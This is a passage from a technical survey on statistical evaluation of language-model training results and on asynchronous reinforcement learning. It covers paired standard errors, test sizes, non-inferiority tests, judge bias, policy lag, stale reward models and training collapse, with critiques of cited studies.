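$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

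Here $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy, which is small enough to ignore in this example.

| Share of questions on which the policies disagree | 95% interval for the asynchronous policy's lead |
|---|---|
| 50% (no relation between their answers) | −3.4 to +4.2 points |
| 25% | −2.3 to +3.1 points |
| 18% | −1.9 to +2.7 points |
| 8% | −1.1 to +1.9 points |

The share of questions on which the two models disagree can't be calculated from their totals alone, but other comparisons suggest a range. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. At this accuracy, that would mean the models disagree on about 25% of questions.

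The two lower figures come from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which studies models stored with fewer bits per weight. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on 17.7% of GSM8K questions, and compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 7.7%. Separately trained policies probably disagree more often than compressed copies of one model, so 25% is the more sensible guess. A loss of about two points therefore remains possible even with pairing.

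Kübler and colleagues test paired results by treating each disagreement as a coin toss. If the GSM8K policies disagreed on 330 questions, the asynchronous one might have been right on 168 and the synchronous one on 162. Tossing a fair coin 330 times would give a split at least that uneven more than three-quarters of the time, so the lead is no evidence that asynchronous training helped.

All these intervals concern two particular trained policies. They leave out the training seed, so the uncertainty about the two schedules is larger.

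### Why 30 problems aren't enough

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Developers often report mean@32, the average over 32 answers per problem, to make the score steadier. If success rates range evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per problem and 5.4 with 32. More sampling couldn't bring it below 5.3, because the test would still have only 30 problems.

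Pairing reduces the error further when two policies tend to fail on the same problems. If their success rates have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval on the difference would be about ±5.9 points with 32 answers per problem from each policy. For someone who cared only about those 30 problems, the interval would be ±3.7 points, because the choice of problems would no longer add error. Most people who use AIME want to measure mathematical ability in general, so the wider interval applies.

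Sampling extra answers to each problem is more useful on a larger test. Wang compared two training runs started from the same checkpoint on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Variation between sampled answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of problems. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

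### The number of questions needed

Before testing, developers can calculate how many questions they need to detect a difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

$V$ is the variance of the difference on one question. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If each policy answers separate questions with accuracy near 50%, $V$ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a one-point difference then takes $7.85 \times 0.5 / 0.01^2$, or about 39,000 questions per policy. If both policies answer the same questions and disagree on 25% of them, the number halves to about 20,000.

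The same formula gives the smallest difference that an existing test can detect with 80% power. These figures assume accuracy near 50% and one answer per question:

| Test | Questions | Unpaired | Paired, 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36 points | 26 points |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 15 points | 11 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 14 points | 10 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
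| IFEval | 541 | 9 points | 6 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5 points | 4 points |

Scores near 0% or 100% vary less, but they have less room to change in one direction. Sampling more answers per question would also let the tests detect smaller differences, especially between closely related policies.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many DROP questions share a passage. In Miller's analysis of an Anthropic model, accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34, so its roughly 9,600 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

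### Seeds and settings in published results

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on mathematics with 20 sampling seeds each and reported that the same model's score varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation on 30 independently answered problems can't exceed 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

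Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens) moved them by up to 8. Running one model on different computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests and a fixed software and hardware set-up.

They then retested models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with automatically checked answers. These are the averages over ten sampling seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds:

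| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The retest didn't reproduce the large gains that Open-RS's developers had reported, but DeepScaleR improved on both exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the improvements fell within the spread of single runs. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times its standard error from sampling.

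Their claim that FastCuRL overfitted to AIME 2024 is also weaker than it looks. Its lead over the starting model fell from 7.6 points on the 2024 exam to 4.7 on the 2025 one, but the standard error of that drop is about as large as the drop, even without including variation from the choice of problems. The evidence of overfitting is stronger for Oat-Zero 7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Since that base model had partly memorised the 2024 exam, training may have brought out memorised answers.

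The ten seeds in this study changed only how answers were sampled from finished models. Pan's 2026 experiments, which cite the study, also include variation between training runs. In those experiments, SAN and its variants had a small average lead over truncated importance sampling, but they were 2.6 to 4.2 points ahead on one data order and 1.4 to 2.4 points behind on another.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

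Developers who adopt asynchronous training for its speed don't need to show that it improves the policy, only that any loss is acceptable. A non-inferiority test is designed for this. They choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, before seeing the results. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the test with an unacceptable loss as the starting assumption, which the data have to overturn. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the new policy's true lead and $m$ the margin, the hypotheses are:

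$$H_0: \Delta_{\text{true}} \le -m \qquad\qquad H_1: \Delta_{\text{true}} > -m$$

The method in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) is to calculate the 95% interval on the difference and check that all of it lies above $-m$. With a margin of two points, the GSM8K result fails if the policies disagreed on 25% of questions, because the interval extends to −2.3. It would just pass if they disagreed on 18%. Failing this check doesn't show that asynchronous training did harm, since the interval also includes zero and gains of up to 3.1 points.

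A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the two languages for four models, but every gap was at most 4.8 points, within its 10-point margin for an acceptable difference. That margin would be far too wide for choosing a training schedule.

For a test with a 5% error rate, 80% power and no true difference, the number of paired questions is about:

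$$n = \frac{6.18\, d}{m^2}$$

With 25% disagreement and no true loss, a two-point margin takes about 3,900 questions and a one-point margin about 15,500. If the policy is really one point worse, showing that the loss is below two points also takes about 15,500, because the true loss is only one point from the margin.

Singh uses this formula for equivalence tests, which must rule out both a large gain and a large loss. Ruling out both with 80% power takes about 39% more questions than the formula gives.

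Few developers state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no such margin for any of them. Without one, developers may be tempted to choose a margin that their results already meet. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this by reporting the tightest margin that its data support, so readers can decide whether it is tight enough.

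### Reading twenty tests at once

A developer who compares two equally good policies on twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the policies were equal.) Intervals must extend about 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the unpaired GSM8K interval from ±3.8 points to ±5.9.

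Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The number of comparisons grows quickly when researchers rank models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, which involves 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant.

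Combining tests can reveal a small loss that they share. Kübler and colleagues pooled all the disagreements across six tests and separately checked for a large drop on any one of them. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21). The check for a drop on one test gave p = 0.014, a possible sign of damage to one skill. But the team ran several checks on many versions of the model, so this could be a false alarm.

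A developer who wants to claim that asynchronous training causes no unacceptable loss on any of the twenty tests doesn't need the usual correction, because every test must pass its non-inferiority check and one lucky result can't establish the claim. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all twenty pass only about 1% of the time, even when the policies are equally good. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 99% power on each test. Developers usually can't achieve that, so they should decide in advance which few tests must pass.

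### Errors in grading

Standard errors based on the number of questions do not account for grading mistakes. In Singh's study, changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, though the model's output was the same.

Judge models make mistakes that depend on the answer. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of the good answers and a share $f$ of the bad ones. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is:

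$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the judge has the same error rates for both policies, its errors multiply the true difference between them by $s - f$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true lead of 5 points appears as 4, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many questions as with an error-free judge.

A judge that treats two policies differently can make one appear better when they are equally good. Suppose both policies are right half the time, but the judge accepts 10% of the first policy's wrong answers and 16% of the second's because the second's are longer. The second policy then appears to lead by 3 points, and adding questions makes this false lead look more certain.

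False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of a policy's answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of those and 3% of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate is 4.7%. About three in five of the flagged answers are safe.

Developers can estimate this bias by having people grade a random sample of each policy's answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They can then correct each policy's score by subtracting the average gap between the judge's grades and the human grades. The sample has to be large. If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of answers, 400 human grades per policy add an uncertainty of about ±4.4 points to the corrected difference, on top of the uncertainty from the test itself. With 4,000 grades per policy, the added uncertainty falls to about ±1.4 points.

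## Results with learned rewards and with one step of policy lag

In tests with a learned reward, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that one step of policy lag did not measurably change a policy's win rate. Lags of dozens of updates lowered the win rate by an amount that depended heavily on the algorithm.

### Longer lags on TL;DR

The researchers varied the lag by making *N* updates per round of generation, with *N* between 1 and 64. Each update used 512 new summaries, and every run lasted 256 updates. At *N* = 64, the policy therefore generated summaries only four times, and its mean lag was 31.5 updates. The policy and the reward model each had 410 million parameters, and the researchers evaluated the results with the gold model.

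Under PPO, the win rate fell as *N* rose, though *N* = 1 and *N* = 2 gave similar results. But all the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Old answers slowed the policy's progress along this curve without worsening the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. They would therefore look harmful if runs were compared after the same number of updates, but not if runs were compared at the same KL divergence.

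The researchers estimated KL divergence roughly, using the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries. This captures only the starting model's part, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A policy that had narrowed to a few summaries that were also likely under the starting model would therefore look closer to that model than it was.

The comparison included two new algorithms. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is similar to PPO but simpler. It has no value function and scores each answer by subtracting the reward of the other answers to the same prompt from the answer's own reward. Best-of-2 samples two summaries and trains the policy to imitate the one with the higher reward.

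| Method | Result as the lag grew |
|---|---|
| PPO | Best with fresh summaries, then a large fall in win rate |
| RLOO | A large fall in win rate |
| Best-of-2 | A large fall in win rate |
| Online DPO | Kept most of its win rate, and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at *N* = 64 |

The version of RLOO in this comparison was already adapted to old data. Other researchers had proposed handling lag by putting the old policy $\mu$ inside a logarithm, but Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that this changes nothing. If $A$ is an answer's score, the two possible updates are:

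$$\nabla\Big[A \log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big] = A\,\nabla\log\pi, \qquad\qquad \nabla\Big[A\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big] = \frac{\pi}{\mu}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi$$

In the left-hand update, $\mu$ disappears because it doesn't depend on the weights being trained. The right-hand update keeps the importance ratio, which the researchers clipped as in PPO. In their test, the win rate of the logarithmic version dropped to zero at *N* = 16, while the clipped version kept learning.

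Online DPO's advantage probably doesn't come from using two summaries per prompt, since Best-of-2 also uses two and wasn't robust. RLOO wasn't robust either, and the appendix lists it as using two, although the main text says one. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from the contrast between a better and a worse answer. This is plausible because the reward model's ranking of two summaries doesn't depend on which version of the policy wrote them. An old pair therefore still provides a valid preference for training, even if the current policy would seldom write either summary.

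### Larger policies and larger reward models

Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the Online DPO runs with larger models, changing one model's size at a time. With the reward model fixed at 410 million parameters, lag hurt larger policies less. At *N* = 16 and *N* = 32, the smallest policy ended far from its best result, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at *N* = 64.

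Enlarging the reward model while keeping the small policy didn't help in the same way. The policy reached a given win rate with less KL divergence, so it exploited the reward model's errors less, but its win rate still fell as lag increased. At *N* = 64, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate.

The study doesn't test why the two changes had different effects. One likely reason is that a better reward model grades summaries more accurately, but those summaries still come from an older policy. A larger policy also starts with a higher win rate (35.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 25.4% for the smallest), so it may need to change less between rounds of generating summaries. The evidence for a general rule about scale is thin, because it covers only three model sizes, one task and Online DPO.

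### One step of lag

The truly asynchronous runs used the schedule with a constant lag of one. On TL;DR, the asynchronous policies matched the synchronous ones in both win rate and KL divergence at all three sizes. This is a fairly demanding test of quality, because the asynchronous runs had a software mismatch as well as old answers. They trained on text generated by vLLM, while the synchronous runs used the training library for both generation and training.

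The same difference makes the TL;DR speeds hard to interpret. The 2.8-billion-parameter run was about 25% faster, but part of that gain came from vLLM.

That run also left hardware idle, because training on three GPUs took twice as long as writing summaries on one. The researchers used the spare time to write four summaries per prompt instead of two, then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair. With half the learning rate and half the updates, the policy reached the same win rate at about 2.5 times the synchronous speed, but with a higher KL divergence from the starting model. When generation was the slower job, making two or three updates on each batch raised the win rate per summary for the two smaller policies, but also moved them further from the starting model. Neither experiment measured how this affected other skills.

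The chatbot comparison, with Llama 3.1 8B and a learned reward, is better controlled because both runs reserved one of eight GPUs for vLLM and used the other seven for training. The two Online DPO runs finished with the same win rate, 57.2%, and very similar KL divergence. Two PPO runs had win rates of 53.0% and 52.6%. Online DPO's lead over PPO may be partly due to length, since PPO's answers were on average more than 60 tokens shorter.

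The last experiment used a verifiable reward. The policy was Rho-1B, a small model trained on mathematical text, which the researchers had fine-tuned on worked GSM8K solutions. It wrote four solutions to each problem, and Online DPO trained it on the best and worst. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.2% in the synchronous run and 52.6% in the asynchronous one.

### Putting the speeds on one scale

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the chatbot run as 38% faster and the GSM8K run as 68% faster, but the first figure is the share of time saved and the second is the increase in speed. A run that takes half the time could be called 50% faster by the first measure or 100% faster by the second.

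| Run | Reward | Score, synchronous and asynchronous | Time, synchronous and asynchronous | Time saved | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Online DPO (main results) | Learned | 57.2%, 57.2% | 230, 142 | 38% | 1.62 |
| Chatbot, Online DPO (appendix) | Learned | 57.2%, 57.2% | 213, 154 minutes | 28% | 1.38 |
| Chatbot, PPO | Learned | 53.0%, 52.6% | 507, 446 minutes | 12% | 1.14 |
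| GSM8K, Online DPO | Verifiable | 52.2%, 52.6% | 218, 129 minutes | 41% | 1.69 |

Measured as time saved, the two headline results are nearly the same, at 38% and 41%. But the paper gives two sets of times for what seem to be the same chatbot runs, and the smaller saving is more believable. A synchronous update took 54 seconds, with 21 for generation and 33 for training. An asynchronous update took 39 seconds, so it was 1.38 times as fast. Without overhead it would have taken 33 seconds and been 1.64 times as fast, so the figure in the main results is close to the theoretical best. The caption for the PPO runs also lists a 38% gain, but the times in the table show a saving of 12%.

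Mathematics gained more because its generation and training times were nearly equal. On GSM8K, generation took 12.2 seconds per update and training took 12.8, so running them together could save almost half the time. For the chatbot, it could save at most 21 seconds out of 54, or 39%. Both runs lost some of the possible gain because passing new weights to the generating GPU takes time and Python lets only one thread execute at once.

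### How much the equal scores establish

The two Online DPO policies both have a win rate of 57.2%, but their true win rates could differ by several points. Every published score for the chatbot is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a test of 500 prompts. If the judge's verdict on the two policies differed on a quarter of those prompts, the 95% interval on the difference would be about ±4.4 points. The GSM8K result is also consistent with a loss of about two points. The tables report one score per method and no spread across training seeds.

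The study also tested each policy only on the task that its reward measured. It has no results for safety, over-refusal or truthfulness, and it did not check whether the chatbot had become worse at mathematics. The similar KL divergences are mildly reassuring, since the policies moved about the same distance from the starting model, but they could have moved in different directions. Only the TL;DR experiments went beyond a lag of one, so the evidence that Online DPO is robust to long lags comes only from short summaries of Reddit posts.

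### Stale answers to harder problems

Stale answers can look worse than fresh ones even when lag does no harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, reports that 58.9% of fresh answers passed, compared with 55.6% of those one step out of date. The stale answers were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, which suggests that more of them were answers to hard problems.

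A difference in the mix of easy and hard problems can by itself produce a gap in pass rates between fresh and stale answers. Suppose the policy passes 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, whatever the lag. If 60% of the fresh answers are to easy problems, 64% of all fresh answers pass. If only 50% of the stale answers are to easy problems, 60% of all stale answers pass.

When the developers compared answers to problems of similar difficulty, the gap vanished, and they concluded that a small lag does almost no damage. But they defined difficulty by the pass rate itself, which weakens the check. Two groups of answers in the 50–60% band can't differ by more than ten points in pass rate, even if lag lowered one group's pass rate into that band. Measuring difficulty with a separate model would avoid the problem. The developers say a "binary reward model" scored each answer +1 or −1. That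 term could mean either a learned model or an automatic checker, so this result can't be counted as evidence about learned rewards.

### A loss designed for old answers

Another approach uses a loss that stays valid whichever policy generated the answer. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) store answers from many generating machines in a shared pool. The training machine draws from this pool, favouring recent or high-reward answers.

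Their loss builds on the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. In logarithms, that policy satisfies this equation for every answer:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, and developers have to estimate it. Trajectory balance trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The target is the same for a fresh answer and one that is 50 updates old, so the method needs no importance ratio.

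Fawkes and Hartford explain in *f-Trajectory Balance* that this kind of squared loss gives the same updates as minimising a KL divergence when the answers are fresh, and still has the same minimum when they are old. The guarantee assumes the policy can satisfy the equation for every answer. A real policy can't, so it will fit the answers in the pool best, and it may still learn little from a pool full of old answers about the ones it now writes.

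Bartoldson and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, preference tuning and red-teaming (searching for prompts that provoke harmful output), with models from Pythia 410M to Qwen 2.5 7B. Across these tasks, they report training at least four times as fast, better results than strong baselines such as Online DPO, and high accuracy even as asynchrony grows. They used TL;DR for preference tuning, and on the project page for *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* they claim a better tradeoff on this task between win rate and KL divergence than earlier methods.

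These results suggest that methods other than Online DPO can also work on stale data with a learned reward. They are less useful for measuring how much lag hurts performance, because a comparison with Online DPO changes both the loss and the age of the answers. The general claims about speed and accuracy also draw on both learned and verifiable rewards, so they can't be treated as results for preference tuning alone.

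### When the reward model goes out of date

A learned reward can become stale even with no policy lag, because the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. This drift is one cause of reward over-optimisation.

A comparison of schedules can confuse the two kinds of staleness. If old answers make the policy change more slowly, as they did with PPO on TL;DR, an asynchronous policy will have changed less than a synchronous one after the same number of updates. Its reward model will then be more accurate, and the asynchronous run may seem less prone to over-optimisation for that reason alone.

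Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited preference data from the starting model wouldn't solve the problem. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the answers that dominate its data. They propose retraining it on the same comparisons with each pair weighted by how much likelier the current policy $\pi$ is to write it than the starting model $\pi_1$:

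$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. People's preference between the two answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the formula and the method needs no new labels.

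The first test of this used a toy problem in which an action is a pair of numbers. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's actions fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then began to drop. With two rounds of retraining, the policy came close to the optimum.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons and judge the final policies. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers, giving three stages. The last two rows of the table come from a chatbot task with short prompts and answers.

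| Policy | Task | Ordinary training | With retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (three seeds) | TL;DR | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | TL;DR | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | TL;DR | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Short Alpaca | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short Alpaca | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Ordinary training used GRPO for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and PPO for the others. The method beat ordinary training in every comparison, and also when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge (70.4% compared with 57.0%). Training took 653 minutes instead of 549. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B probably reflects a weak baseline, since PPO did worse on that model than on the smaller one and worse than DPO, which scored 64.8%.

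The reweighting probably did not cause most of these gains. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the original model to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from the original model. In a single-seed test, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model.

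The weights were also nearly equal. The researchers capped each one at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002, and a pair that had become a trillion times less likely still had a weight of 0.97. Part of the remaining gain might come from switching to a newly trained reward model, whose errors the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would settle the question.

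### Collecting new comparisons

The more expensive remedy is iterated RLHF, which means collecting preferences on the policy's latest answers and repeating the whole process. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how best to do this. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight seeds.

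In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, however the researchers combined their preference data. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This is partly because, with pooling, the fourth reward model had four times as much data as the first. But a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so newer data helped even when the amount stayed the same.

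The small first dataset may exaggerate the benefit of further rounds. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and a developer with 30,000 comparisons would start with a much better reward model. Even with the small first dataset, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

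Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds gave no clear gain over using the latest model. Combining reward models helped more when they were larger. With 160-million-parameter reward models, training the policy on the average or lowest of their scores gave results close to those from pooled data.

Results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers were so uniform that they gave a better reward model little variety to score. Starting from a blend of the previous policy's weights and its own starting weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised badly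 did not recover.

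## What growing policy lag does to mathematics, reasoning and tool use

Researchers have studied long lags most thoroughly with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code and tasks that need tools. None of the experiments in this section used human preferences, so the results may not apply to training with a learned reward.

### Slower learning and collapse

The mildest effect of lag is slower early learning. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for 400 updates, with a different cap in each run on the lag of admitted answers. Learning slowed as the cap rose, with the longest delay at a cap of 8. They report no collapse in these runs.

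Training did collapse in other runs. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems with GRPO, using answers that were 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. The run with fresh answers stayed stable. The run with a lag of 8 looked healthy until about update 220, when its reward and accuracy collapsed. The runs with lags of 16 and 32 collapsed at about updates 150 and 130, and none of the three recovered. A test of only 200 updates would have missed the collapse at a lag of 8.

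Clipping partly determines whether stale answers slow a policy's learning or make it collapse. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates on each batch of answers. With the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the band and stopped contributing, and accuracy levelled off early. With a band of 0 to 5, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed. Clipping tightly enough to keep training stable discarded much of the useful information in the old answers.

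A results table can hide a collapse if it reports each run's best checkpoint, because it leaves out any later drop in score. Tian and colleagues tested their models every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. The main results in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* also come from the best checkpoint.

### How a run collapses

Huang and colleagues recorded a training run as it collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with an exact-match reward and a maximum policy lag of 10, using truncated importance sampling that capped each answer's importance ratio at 8.

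The effective sample size declined gradually and then collapsed, which means a few answers with large ratios had come to dominate each update. The KL divergence between the version generating answers and the version being trained on them then jumped, and the training reward and MATH-500 accuracy dropped abruptly. These later changes may be so sudden because a larger gap between the two versions makes the next batch of ratios even more unequal.

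Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a maximum lag of 12. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the accuracy of a model of that size fell to almost zero within about 50 updates.

A falling effective sample size is therefore a useful warning, but the order of events doesn't prove that unequal weights cause the collapse. Huang and colleagues propose lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls. In a separate test, training at a tenth of the usual learning rate also made the run more stable, although the policy learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. Their remedy might therefore work partly because it makes updates smaller.

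Xu and colleagues found a different warning sign in the gradient, the direction in which each update pushes the model's weights. They measured the cosine similarity of consecutive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It stayed near 0 in synchronous training. With a lag of 8, it rose at about update 180, roughly 40 updates before the collapse. With a lag of 16, it rose at about update 80, roughly 70 updates before the collapse. They attribute the rise to old answers that don't reflect the policy's latest changes, so training keeps making the same correction and overshoots.

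Song and colleagues, including Xu, found this warning less dependable. When settings were only just unstable, the similarity first settled at the level of a stable run and rose only around the collapse, so a low reading does not guarantee that a run is safe.

The two accounts seem to conflict, since a few dominant answers should make updates erratic, while repeated corrections should make them consistent. Both could be right because the training losses differ. Huang and colleagues weighted whole answers by up to 8, whereas the GRPO runs clipped each token's ratio, which limits how much one answer can dominate. Nobody has tested this by measuring both signs under both losses.

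The most direct evidence about what causes the collapse comes from Tian and colleagues, who tested the effect of removing different parts of the update. In their collapsing runs, training kept lowering the probability of the same stored low-scoring answers, until some tokens were less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old policy generated them. Removing only those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first of them did.

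The reason is that GRPO corrects each token separately. If one token in an answer has a ratio of 0.0001 and a later one has a ratio of 0.9, GRPO gives the later token a weight of 0.9. A full correction would multiply the two ratios and give it a weight of 0.00009, because the current policy would almost never produce the text before it. Training therefore makes large changes to how the policy continues text that it now rarely produces, and those changes can spread to other text through the shared weights.

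### Two scaling laws

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters as much as the lag. Song and colleagues trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on MATH using GRPO without any additional correction for staleness. They combined three transfer intervals with four learning rates. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the update at which training collapsed:

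| Transfer interval | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Song and colleagues summarise the pattern in two laws. If $S$ is the transfer interval and $\eta$ the learning rate, then roughly:

$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{S}, \qquad t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{c}{\eta}$$

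Under the first law, the largest stable learning rate halves when the interval doubles. In the table, every run with $S\eta$ of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Under the second law, an unstable run lasts longer at a lower learning rate, whatever the interval. For these models, $c$ was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

Suppose a developer trains the 3-billion-parameter model with an interval of 16 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. Their product is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, so the run is stable. Doubling the interval to 32 doubles the product, and the run collapses after $3.2 \times 10^{-5} / 10^{-7} = 320$ updates. Halving the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-8}$ restores the original product, and a run with these settings stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. But each update now changes the policy about half as much, so the developer may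 need about twice as many. Doubling the interval is worthwhile only if it saves enough time per update to make up for the extra updates.

Lowering the learning rate by too little only postpones the collapse. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a test of 300 updates would have missed it. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$ the model was still stable after about 1,400 updates, although the second law predicts collapse at update 400. The second law evidently applies only to runs on the unstable side of the boundary.

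Song and colleagues explain the first law by how far the policy moves between transfers. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the error from stale answers grows no faster than this distance, which is at most proportional to $S\eta$. If the error is large enough and pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved, the policy starts to drift.

The second law follows if the drift has a steady speed. The researchers used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. At a steady speed, a policy that fails after drifting a certain distance will take twice as long to fail if the learning rate is halved. This part of the theory assumes that the drift continues through each transfer of new weights, which the researchers don't prove.

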